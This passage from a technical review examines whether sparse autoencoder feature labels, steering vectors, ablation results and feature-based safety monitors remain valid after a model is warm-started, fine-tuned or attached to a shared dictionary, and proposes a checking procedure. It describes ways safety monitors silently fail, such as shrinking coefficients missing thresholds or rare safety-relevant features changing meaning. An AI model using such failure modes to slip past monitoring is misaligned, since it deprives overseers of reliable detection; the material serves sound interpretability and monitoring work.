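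In a series of checkpoints, complete shrinkage would make features seem to appear later than they did. The 32-checkpoint study used a different penalty, which levels off when a feature fires strongly, and its probes are further evidence that the vector lengths are meaningful. Bayazit and colleagues used the L1 penalty, and their ablation measure doesn't avoid the problem because removing a feature whose vector has shrunk to zero has no effect. Some of their checkpoint-specific features may therefore also have existed at earlier or later checkpoints.

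Crosscoders can also miss features that are new, because training favours shared ones. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) measured how much a BatchTopK crosscoder missed in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. They added the crosscoder's reconstruction of the difference between chat and base activations to the base activations, then ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. This closed 60% of the gap to the chat model's normal predictions, but adding the part of the difference that the crosscoder had missed instead also closed 60%. Using the reconstruction from an SAE trained directly on the difference closed 88%.

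### The cost of training on everything at once

A crosscoder needs an encoder and a decoder for every checkpoint. With 98,304 features, activations with 768 entries and 32 checkpoints, it has about 4.8 billion parameters, 30 times as many as Pythia-160M. Each of the 800 million training tokens also has to pass through all 32 checkpoints, which takes 25.6 billion passes. Xu and colleagues' chain of 57 SAEs needed 1.1 billion passes, though for another model and dictionary size. Using 16 checkpoints instead of 32 halves both the parameters and the passes, and in the Pythia study it gave nearly the same overall results.

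Small comparisons take modest compute. Bayazit and colleagues estimate that training takes 6 hours on one A100 graphics card for two checkpoints and 12 hours for three. Checkpoints that were far apart in training produced more dead features and slightly worse reconstructions.

Timing is a bigger obstacle for a team whose model is still training. The team can't train the crosscoder until it has all the checkpoints, and if it trains a new one for each later checkpoint, the feature numbers change each time. A standard crosscoder also computes its coefficients from every checkpoint's activations, so a monitor built on it would have to run the old checkpoints alongside the new one.

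### Attaching a new model to a frozen dictionary

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) offer a way to avoid both problems. They trained one dictionary of 32,768 features on four small base models from different developers (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B). Because the models split text into different tokens, the researchers first matched stretches of tokens that decode to the same text in all four.

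Each of the four models has an encoder that computes its own coefficients. The method scales the four sets to equal length, adds them up, and keeps the same 128 features for every model, those with the highest totals. In half of the training steps, the selection uses only one randomly chosen model's coefficients, so that each encoder can work without the others. The loss also trains each model's coefficients to reconstruct the other three models' activations, which ties a feature number to similar content in every model. With only one model running, the shared dictionary left 19.7% of the variance unexplained on average, compared with 16.9% for fully trained separate SAEs.

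To add a fifth model, Ognev and colleagues freeze everything belonging to the first four, including their encoders, decoders and feature labels. They train only a new encoder, decoder and biases for the fifth. For each piece of text, the four original models supply the 128 features to use, and the new parts learn to reconstruct the fifth model's activation from them. In half of the training steps, the new encoder selects the features itself. Without those steps, the new encoder for Qwen3.5-2B explained only 35% of the variance on its own, compared with 78% with them.

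The new model therefore gets its own decoder vectors, and only the numbering and the labels stay fixed. An attachment trains as many parameters as a separate SAE of the same size, about 134 million for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. It saves more work on labelling than on training. The attachments with published times took 45 to 67 minutes on one graphics card, compared with about four hours for the original joint run.

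The case closest to a warm start is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose base version was one of the original four models. After attachment, its explained variance was 1.006 times that of a dedicated SAE. The original dictionary's ratio is 0.999 in the same comparison but 0.966 against fully trained SAEs. This suggests that the dedicated SAEs in the first comparison were probably trained only briefly, like the attached parts, so the 1.006 shows roughly equal explained variance at a short training budget.

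The tests of when features fire are more informative about the labels. For a typical feature, the coefficients in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had a correlation of 0.79 with those in the original four models, and 31 of the 50 strongest positions were the same. The original four agreed with one another equally well. When SAEs were trained separately on different models and their features were matched afterwards, the correlation was 0.43 and 13.5 of the 50 strongest positions were shared.

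Ognev and colleagues also examined six labelled features individually, including ones for praise, hedging and the conditional "would". In three attached models, the coefficients correlated at 0.64 to 0.99 with those in the original models, and the strongest examples came from similar contexts. But these were favourable cases, because the team had searched for 13 families of concepts and kept only features that responded to the concept in all four original models.

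A broader label test covered 100 features in the original four models but did not include any attached models. Only 17% of the features had a label that scored at least 0.9 for clarity in at least one model. Across all four models, those labels averaged 0.85 for clarity but only 0.21 for faithfulness, which measures whether changing the feature has the effect the label implies. Faithfulness scores were only weakly correlated between models (0.37). A shared label is therefore more useful for monitoring than for steering.

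All the training text was English educational web pages, so the results are weak evidence about chat. The dictionary also gains no new features when a model is added. If chat training creates a refusal feature like those Minder and colleagues found, the attached decoder has to represent it with existing features, and tests on web pages would barely reveal the poor fit. Ognev and colleagues caution that one instruction-tuned model is not enough to establish the general case.

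They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a fresh encoder and decoder even though its base version already had a trained pair. Copying that pair would combine the two methods by warm-starting the weights and using the frozen models as a fixed reference for the features. They did not report trying this.

### Choosing between the three approaches

None of these shared dictionaries started from an already labelled SAE. A team that has one would have to label a new dictionary once before it could benefit from attaching later models, while a chain of warm starts can begin from the team's existing SAE.

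| | Chain | Separate SAEs matched afterwards | Shared dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | One full run, then a short one per checkpoint | One full run per checkpoint, plus matching | Every training token passes through every checkpoint, and parameters grow with their number; attaching a model later adds one encoder and decoder |
| When training can start | At the first checkpoint; each later SAE waits for the one before | As soon as each checkpoint exists, in any order or in parallel | When all the chosen checkpoints exist; later models can join only if the design allows attachment |
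| What ties a feature number to a feature | The copied starting weights, which training can change | Nothing during training; afterwards, a similarity threshold | Shared coefficients in a crosscoder, or shared selection and cross-reconstruction in SharedSAE; one concept can still split across numbers |

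## Checking which old labels and analyses still hold

The most direct way to check old labels after a warm start is to score them on the retrained dictionary's features. No published study seems to have done this. SharedSAE's label tests come close, but they did not include the models added to its dictionary later. Each team therefore has to check its own labels, and what it should check depends on how it uses each feature.

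### What each use of a feature requires

A label describes when a feature fires, so it stays true as long as the firing pattern doesn't change, even if the decoder vector does. Other uses of the feature require more than a stable firing pattern.

| Use | What has to persist | How it can fail while the label stays true |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Firing pattern and scale of the coefficients | The coefficients shrink and no longer reach the threshold |
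| Steering vector | Decoder vector and the model's response to it | The model moves the concept to another direction |
| Ablation result | Firing pattern, scale, decoder vector and the response of later layers | Later layers stop using the feature |
| Circuit diagram | All of these for every feature, and every link between features | One link weakens |

Suppose feature 4,217 has the label "legal citations", and after a warm start it fires on the same tokens at half its former strength. The label is still true, but a monitor with a threshold of 5 that used to receive values of 8 now receives 4 and flags nothing. Adding the decoder vector at a fixed strength steers the model as before, while ablating the feature removes only half as much. In the formula from Li, with a strength ratio of 0.5 and both cosines at 1, the old and new contributions differ by 0.25, the limit for predicting that an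 ablation carries over.

Circuit diagrams are the most fragile. If each of 20 links independently has a 95% chance of surviving, the whole diagram has a 36% chance.

### Labels that outlast decoder vectors

During pretraining, a feature's firing pattern can settle long before its decoder vector does. *Features have life history. And we should care* trained separate TopK SAEs at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, on four layers of each model. It matched features between neighbouring checkpoints by the correlation of their firing patterns over 20,000 tokens, accepting matches with a correlation of at least 0.5. It then selected the features that kept a match at four or more of the six checkpoints after training began, which gave 51 features in the smaller model and 49 in the larger.

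The firing patterns of these persistent features were largely settled by update 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. Their decoder vectors at that point barely resembled the final ones and kept changing direction for the rest of training.

To measure how much the change in decoder direction matters, the researchers put the decoder vectors from update 1,000 into the final SAEs and changed nothing else. When the models ran on the resulting reconstructions, the loss rose by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. These increases mean that the probability of the correct next token fell by factors of about 2.6 and 1.8 on average.) Ablating the same features raised the loss by 0.90 and 0.52 nats. The early decoder vectors were therefore no better than removing the features, even though the features fired on much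 the same tokens as before.

The researchers also paired the early encoder rows with the final decoder vectors, which raised the loss by 0.58 and 0.44 nats. The old encoder rows did not keep working on the new activations. The firing patterns lasted only in the sense that each newly trained SAE had a feature that fired on similar tokens. A team that moves a monitor to a new checkpoint therefore has to update the encoder row, as a warm start does, and then confirm that the firing pattern has lasted.

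Several choices limit how far these results apply to an ordinary labelled feature. The researchers selected the persistent features for stable firing, which built in some of their stability. Most features were much less stable. Of the features present at update 1,000 in the smaller model, 43% of the quarter that fired most broadly lasted to the end, compared with 0.6% of the quarter that fired most narrowly.

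The study ignored any feature that fired on fewer than 0.5% of tokens, so even those narrow features were common for an SAE. Each SAE for the smaller model had 49,152 features, of which 32 fired on each token, so the average feature fired on 0.065% of tokens. Only 2,408 features across the four final SAEs, about 1% of the total, met the cut-off. In the GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues, even the stable features fired on just 0.44% of tokens on average, slightly under the cut-off.

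The SAEs also trained on only about 256,000 activations (4,000 steps of 64), compared with 15 million for most steps of the SAE-Track chain. Decoder vectors take longer to settle than reconstruction does, so part of their apparent change in direction may come from incomplete training. Incomplete training is unlikely to explain all of the change, because the crosscoders trained on 32 Pythia checkpoints also showed large changes of direction around update 1,000.

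The increase in loss from ablation came mainly from features with poor labels. In the smaller model, ablating the 19 persistent features with poor labels raised the loss by 0.91 nats, with a wide margin of error (0.06 to 2.55), while ablating the 32 with reasonably good labels raised it by 0.001. Many of the poorly labeled features fire on broken characters and text fragments. The damage from early decoder vectors probably also came mainly from features that nobody would choose for steering.

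### Firing patterns that change under fine-tuning

The evidence so far points against the same researchers' prediction that fine-tuning will rotate decoder vectors but leave firing patterns unchanged. Batra and colleagues found that nearly all decoder vectors were preserved after a warm start, and studies that kept the SAE unchanged have found large shifts in which features fire.

Galichin and colleagues ran one of these studies on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained TopK SAEs on the base models, with 65,536 features and 100 active per token, and applied them unchanged to the chat models at three depths. Unexplained variance rose by about 5% when the base model read chat text instead of web text, and by another 2 to 3% when the chat model replaced it, so most of the increase came from the change of text. The transferred SAEs did about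 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models.

Although this loss was modest, different features were firing. The researchers ran the same web text through both models of each pair and kept the tokens on which the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of all tokens, depending on depth. On these tokens, the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If 100 features fire in each model, this means that they share 18 to 67 features.

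Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing features in new contexts. The reconstruction results support this. On the same selected tokens, the SAE's squared error on the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations, so the SAE captured part of what had changed.

The overlap is harder to interpret because the measure weights every active feature equally. A TopK SAE keeps exactly 100 features, and a small change in the activation can move features near the cut-off into or out of that set. Some of the lost overlap may therefore involve weak firing that the labels weren't meant to describe. The selected tokens are also the ones on which the models differ most, so the figures don't apply to text in general.

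The change clearly matters in one of the study's cases, where some existing features came to fire on harmful requests after chat training and helped produce the model's refusals.

### Whether the old label is still true

Chat training may leave an old label accurate but seriously incomplete. Suppose a feature was labeled "warnings about crime" based on web pages. Before chat training, it fired on 100 passages, all of them warnings. It now fires on the same 100 and on 300 harmful requests, so the label describes only a quarter of the passages that activate it. Someone who used the feature to find warnings would get three false alarms for every correct result.

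The label may also have been incomplete from the start if nobody had tested the feature on harmful requests in the base model. To check, a team can run the same harmful requests through both checkpoints and apply the same unchanged SAE to each. If the feature fires in both, the original examples were too narrow. If it fires only in the chat model, training changed how the model uses it. The label needs rewriting in either case, but only the second result gives reason to doubt other labels written from the same kind of text.

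Published work often doesn't check whether old labels still hold. Chopra, for example, took the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the activations, added them to the original activations, and recorded which features switched on or off most often. Chopra then looked up the stored labels for these features and used a language model to sort them into seven categories. At layer 22, code was the most common category for two tasks that involve no programming, with 4 of 10 features for MultiNLI and 5 of 20 for school maths problems.

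Chopra concludes that fine-tuning disturbs features unrelated to its task. This may be right, but a "code" feature that switches on for sentences without code may have changed its meaning, or its label may have been too narrow from the start. Chopra didn't score the labels again, so we can't tell which.

*SAE as a Crystal Ball* assumes that a feature usually represents similar concepts after fine-tuning, citing the report on the first Gemma Scope collection. Its own experiments offer some indirect support. When the researchers zeroed the features that had changed most during maths training, accuracy on maths problems fell quickly, while zeroing random features did little harm. This shows that the changed features matter for maths, but their labels could still be wrong.

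### Similar directions with different effects

A label can also hold when an ablation result no longer does. Li tested this in the main experiment on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that process images. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds, sampled 128 features from each, and paired each feature with its closest match in each of the other four SAEs, for a total of 2,560 pairs per setting. A pair passed if ablating the match changed the model's output in nearly the same way as ablating the original.

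| Setting | Pairs that passed | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Of those, pairs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 208 (41%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 281 (21%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 226 (11%) |

One cosine compares the pair's encoder rows, and the other compares its decoder vectors. No pair with either cosine at 0.7 or below passed, so a low cosine is a reliable reason to reject an old ablation result, but a high cosine is much weaker evidence for keeping it. Li used separate data to fit a rule for predicting which pairs would pass, and that rule required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96, so the usual cut-off of 0.7 is far too lenient for deciding which ablation results to keep.

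Li also tried to test whether the two features in a pair had the same meaning, by naming each feature after the type of object it fired on. More than nine in ten features got no name. Where both features in a pair had names, the names agreed in all 201 pairs that passed and in 29 of the 30 that failed. This is a hint that two features can share a label but have different effects, though Li considers the numbers too small for a conclusion, and names such as "dog" are coarse.

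These SAEs were trained from independent random initializations. A warm-started feature begins as a copy of the old one, so it would probably pass more often. Li didn't test warm starts or language models, so the failure rates in the table are a good reason to repeat important ablations, but they can't be used to estimate how many will fail.

### The closest tests after a warm start

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* comes closest to testing old uses on a retrained SAE. It uses features from fine-tuned SAEs for 35 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising a language or a news topic. Each classifier uses either all the features or only the one, two or five whose average coefficients differ most between the two classes.

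Fine-tuning closed most of the reconstruction gap between the models trained on their own output and the control series. In Pythia-160M, classifiers that used all the features also did about as well as the control. Classifiers that used only a few features still did worse, and those that used just one were furthest behind the control. The information was still there but had spread over more features, so a monitor that depends on one feature could get worse even while unexplained variance stays low.

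In Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, fine-tuning the SAE largely repaired the few-feature classifiers. Ablation tests gave mixed results in both models. The changes to the models were also unusually harmful. By the fifth generation, Pythia's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was more than twice that of the control.

The tests chose the best features separately for each SAE, so they don't show whether a task's best feature before the warm start was still the best afterwards. A monitor tied to an old feature number can't switch features this way, so it may lose more accuracy than these classifiers did.

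A second case shows that SAEs can reconstruct activations better and still do worse on a task. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, the detector's SAEs had better L0 and unexplained variance than the base model's SAEs, but the base model's SAEs were far better at detecting machine-written text. This suggests that a monitor that judges text can keep using the old model and the old SAE, though this means running a second model. A monitor of what the new model is doing has to use the new model's activations.

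### A procedure for checking labels

Before the fine-tune, the team saves each labelled feature's label, its score, its top examples with their coefficients, any monitoring threshold and the results of important interventions. It also sets aside a fixed body of text that includes both the kind used for the original labels and the kind the new model will process. The checks below are ordered from least to most effort, so a feature that fails an early check doesn't need the later ones.

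The team runs the old top examples through the new model and the warm-started SAE and compares the new coefficients with the old ones. If the feature is inactive on most of the examples, the old label no longer holds. If it still fires on all of them, that is only weak evidence for the label, because the feature may also have started to fire on other things, or may have narrowed to one sense of a word such as "firm".

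**Correlate the firing patterns on the fixed text.** This finds changes outside the top examples, but one number can't show what kind of change took place. Suppose a feature used to fire with equal strength on 100 tokens. If it now fires on those and on 100 others, the cosine similarity of the two firing patterns is

$$\frac{100}{\sqrt{100 \times 200}} \approx 0.71$$

If the feature has instead stopped firing on half of the original tokens, the similarity is $50/\sqrt{100 \times 50}$, which is also 0.71. The team should therefore also record the share of the old firing that remains and the share of the new firing that was there before. A null step provides the baseline.

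The text has to be long enough for the feature to fire many times. A feature that fires on 0.44% of tokens needs about 23,000 tokens to fire 100 times, while one that fires once per million tokens needs 100 million. For very rare features, it is more efficient to collect passages that fit the label and to search the new model's own text for unexpected firing.

A team can test an old label by scoring it on the new checkpoint's activations. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the standard SAEBench score as the share of passages for which a language model correctly predicts from the label whether the feature fires. Scoring usually begins with writing a new label, so the team has to skip that step and supply the old one. It should score the old label on both checkpoints with the same passages, and score a new label as well if the old one does badly.

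| Old label, old checkpoint | Old label, new checkpoint | New label, new checkpoint | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Not needed | The label still holds on this kind of text |
| High | Low | High | The feature has changed and needs the new label |
| High | Low | Low | The feature no longer has a clear meaning |
| Low | Low | High | The old label was poor from the start |

A high score for the new label doesn't mean that the old feature survived. The partly random SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also got labels that scored well.

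The choice of passages can decide the result. If the feature fires in only 10 of 100 passages, predicting no firing every time scores 90%, so about half of the passages should be ones where it fires. Some of the others should still fit the label or resemble what it describes. As Gerasimov and colleagues describe the score, the language model predicts only whether the feature fires on any token in the passage. If the feature has moved from firing on a legal citation to firing on the verb after it, the score may not change.

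Small drops in the score could easily be sampling noise. With 100 passages and a true accuracy of 85%, the score has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. The difference between two such scores from separate sets of passages has a standard error of about 5 points.

A team can also test a label by writing new passages that fit it and checking whether the feature fires on them. Tian and colleagues found eight features with label scores above 0.9 that fired on none of the passages written for them. Three of these may have failed to fire because the passages opened with the relevant text, so a team should put some ordinary text before it.

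A monitor's threshold needs recalibrating even if the feature's label passes. The team runs ordinary messages through the new model, records the feature's highest coefficient in each, and sets the threshold so that only an acceptable share of messages exceeds it. If that share is 1 in 1,000, about ten of 10,000 messages will exceed the threshold, with chance variation of about three either way. With 100,000 messages, about 100 will, give or take ten. The team then measures what share of known positive cases exceeds the new threshold. If that share has dropped, the feature separates the cases less well than before, and moving the threshold can only trade missed cases for false alarms.

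The team repeats the key interventions. To recheck a steering result, it steers with the new decoder vector at several strengths and compares the effect with that of a random vector of the same length. To recheck an ablation, it repeats the original experiment on the new model and checks whether the specific claim still holds, for example that the ablation lowers the score for "s" after an apostrophe.

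Li's formula can help a team decide which ablations to repeat first. The team applies both the old and the warm-started SAE to the new model and compares what the feature adds in each. In Li's tests, this method mispredicted 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for the rule based on the two cosines. At DINOv2's layer 6, it added 0.01 seconds per pair, while running the later layers added 1.08 seconds.

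The comparison can't replace the full experiment. The contributions of one of Li's pairs differed by only 0.18 at the edited layer but by 0.45 at the output, and the mismatch persisted on new images. The comparison also uses a single model, so it can't show whether the feature affects the new checkpoint's later layers as it did the old one's.

### How many labels to check

A team with 65,536 labels can't examine them all closely, but a random sample can put a limit on the failure rate. If a share $p$ of labels has failed, the chance of drawing $n$ labels without a single failure is $(1-p)^n$. For a failure rate of 5%, this chance drops below 5% when

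$$0.95^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

So 59 randomly drawn features with no failure support a failure rate below 5% at 95% confidence. A limit of 1% takes 299 features.

Even a good dictionary can fail this standard. If only 1% of labels have failed, a sample of 59 has a 45% chance of including at least one failure. The team can allow for this by drawing a larger sample, since the same 5% limit holds with one failure among 93 features or two among 124. The team should choose the sample size in advance, because adding features after an unwelcome result weakens the guarantee.

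The limit applies only to the group the team samples from. If rarely firing features are a small part of the dictionary, a sample of all live features will include few of them, and they are the most likely to have changed. The team can instead draw 59 features from each of three groups (those that fire often, moderately and rarely), or 177 in total. It should also sample only labels that scored well on the old checkpoint, so that labels that were already wrong don't count as new failures.

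The limit on the share of wrong labels also depends on how reliably the check detects failures. If it misses one failure in five, 59 clean results support a limit of about 6.3% instead of 5%. Even with a 5% limit, more than 3,000 labels in a dictionary of this size could be wrong, with no indication of which ones.

### Features that need individual checks

A random sample is very unlikely to catch failures in the few features that a safety measure depends on. If a dictionary of 65,536 features contains ten that feed safety monitors, a sample of 59 has less than a 1% chance of including any of them. All ten could fail while the overall failure rate stays far below 5%.

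Old labels are also probably more likely than average to fail for features used in safety monitoring. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, just 100 features accounted for 25% of the total change in SAE coefficients after maths training. If the new checkpoint comes from safety training, features for harmful requests and refusals may well be among those that change most, as they were in the chat models of Galichin and colleagues. Features for dangerous but unusual behaviour are also likely to fire rarely, which makes their firing patterns less likely to persist. If a feature stops firing on the behaviour it used to detect, the monitor's output is the same as when that behaviour is absent.

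Every feature used in a safety monitor or a safety-related edit therefore needs the full procedure. The features whose coefficients changed most are the next to check, and a team can identify many of them before the new checkpoint exists. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* describes a test that put worked answers from the planned training data into the old model's prompt and recorded which features changed. Of the 100 features that changed most in this test, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most after the actual fine-tuning.

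The sample-size calculation also applies to the passages used to test a single monitor. If the monitor catches all of 59 independent examples of the behaviour, its miss rate on that kind of example is below 5% at 95% confidence. Fifty-nine variations on one prompt are much weaker evidence, because the monitor is likely to catch or miss them together. The examples should cover the range of sources, styles and languages the monitor will be used on. To measure false alarms, the team should separately test passages that resemble the behaviour but don't contain it.

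When a feature fails the check, the team should relabel it or remove it from the monitor, and record the checkpoint at which the old label stopped applying. Old ablation results and circuit diagrams may still be correct for the checkpoint they came from, so the team should keep them on record under that checkpoint's name.
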